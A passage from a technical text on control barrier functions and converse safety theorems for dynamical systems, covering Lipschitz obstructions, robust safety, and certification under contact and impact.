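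A control barrier function must also not fall by more than a fixed fraction per step, and this can rule out every Lipschitz certificate. Suppose the state x lies between −½ and ½ and there is only one action. From x ≥ 0 the next state is x², and from negative states the system moves away from 0 until it fails. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and the sign of B(x) = x certifies it. But a system that starts at ½ is within 10⁻³⁰⁸ of 0 after ten steps. A valid Lipschitz B cannot be positive at 0, because it would then also be positive at slightly negative states, which are unsafe. On the safe set, B is therefore at most a constant multiple of x, so it has to shrink faster than any fixed fraction allows. The function 1/ln(1/x) halves at each step and so meets the requirement, but its slope at 0 is infinite, so it is not Lipschitz.

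Converse theorems derive a certificate from safety. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, review and extend them for continuous time, where the barrier condition limits how fast B may fall at each value of B. They call a set safe if some locally Lipschitz controller keeps the system inside it. If such a set is closed and bounded and has a smooth edge, then by an earlier theorem every continuously differentiable function with the right signs and a non-zero gradient on the edge is a control barrier function. This holds because the safe controller never lowers B at the edge, and elsewhere B can fall only at a limited rate because the set is bounded.

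When a safe set is unbounded, one function describing it may be a barrier function while another is not. Mestres and Cortés give the example ẋ = xy + 1, ẏ = −y + u, where u is the control. The system can never leave the set x ≥ 0, because x grows at rate 1 whenever x = 0. But B = x is not a barrier function, because at any fixed positive x it can fall arbitrarily fast if y is negative enough. The function eʸx describes the same set and is a barrier function, because it never falls when u = 0.

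Every safe set provably has a barrier function B if B may be zero inside the set. But such a function can be useless for a filter, as with the discounted worst margin, which is zero throughout the safe set.

A safe set can have a smooth certificate even when every safe controller is discontinuous. In another of their examples, B = 10 − x² − y² is a valid barrier function for a disc. On the edge of the disc, the permitted controls form an interval around −1 when x is below 1 and an interval around 1 when x is above 2. For x between 1 and 2, both intervals are permitted but they don't touch, so any safe controller has to jump from one to the other. That controller's value function may jump too.

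Some safe systems have no continuous barrier of the usual kind. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2022), in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, construct a smooth system in the plane that stays at the origin if it starts there. Infinitely many circular orbits surround the origin, and between neighbouring circles the system spirals outwards. They count every state except the origin as unsafe. Under their sign convention, a barrier must be positive at unsafe states, at most zero at the origin, and never increase along a trajectory. Its value on each circle is then no higher than on the circles inside it. If the barrier is continuous, these values approach its value at the origin as the circles shrink, so it cannot be positive on any circle.

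This example is extreme because the safe set is a single point, and the difficulty comes from requirements on trajectories outside it. Maghenem and Sanfelice prove that, under mild conditions, every safe system has a barrier that also depends on time. This barrier is locally Lipschitz if the dynamics are.

Such cases disappear if the system is robustly safe, meaning that it stays safe even when a disturbance up to some small limit is added at every moment. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, proves that every robustly safe ordinary differential equation has a barrier certificate, and constructs one from the states the system can reach in a finite time. Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, obtains a smooth barrier that tolerates any disturbance smaller than the original limit, in both continuous and discrete time. Liu's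 theorem assumes locally Lipschitz dynamics and some separation between the reachable states and the unsafe ones.

In the clipped system, a start at exactly 0 is safe, but any push to the left makes the system fail. If it starts at 0.1 or above, it can withstand a push of 0.015 at every step, because 1.15 × 0.1 − 0.015 = 0.1. A robust certificate must therefore exclude a strip of safe states next to the jump. The strip's width depends on the size of the push the system must withstand.

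### Contact and impact

The induction works for any dynamics, including a puck that hits the tip of a wedge. Verification is harder in that case, because a box that contains the tip leads to two separate groups of next states, however small the box is. If both groups are safe, the box can still pass. Otherwise, a thin strip around the tip remains uncertified. When the dynamics are linear on each side of the contact, a solver can use another binary variable to record which side applies.

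In continuous time, an impact changes the velocity instantly, so a condition on the rate of change of B does not cover it. A proof also has to check that B is still non-negative immediately after each possible impact. Systems that combine smooth motion with such instant changes are called hybrid systems. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) is one paper on barrier certificates for them.

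Contact also limits which converse theorems apply. Liu's theorem does not apply if the dynamics are not locally Lipschitz. Maghenem and Sanfelice's most general theorem allows the velocity to take any value in a set, which can describe dry friction, where the force at rest is whatever is needed to prevent sliding. The barrier it provides may be discontinuous. The theorem assumes continuous trajectories, so it does not cover impacts that change the state instantly.

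Contact is a more serious problem for rollout certification. The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, L_f, is infinite at the wedge, so the error bound becomes useless once the tube touches the tip. If the tube stays on one side, a local Lipschitz constant is enough. Otherwise the calculation has to follow a separate tube for each outcome, and ten uncertain contacts in a row, with two possible outcomes each, could require 1,024 tubes.

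Random trials can certify a safe set without modification, because the formula is the same for smooth and discontinuous dynamics. But the certificate applies only to the simulator, and small errors in simulated contact can put the puck on the wrong side of the wedge. Running more trials in the same simulator would not reveal that error.
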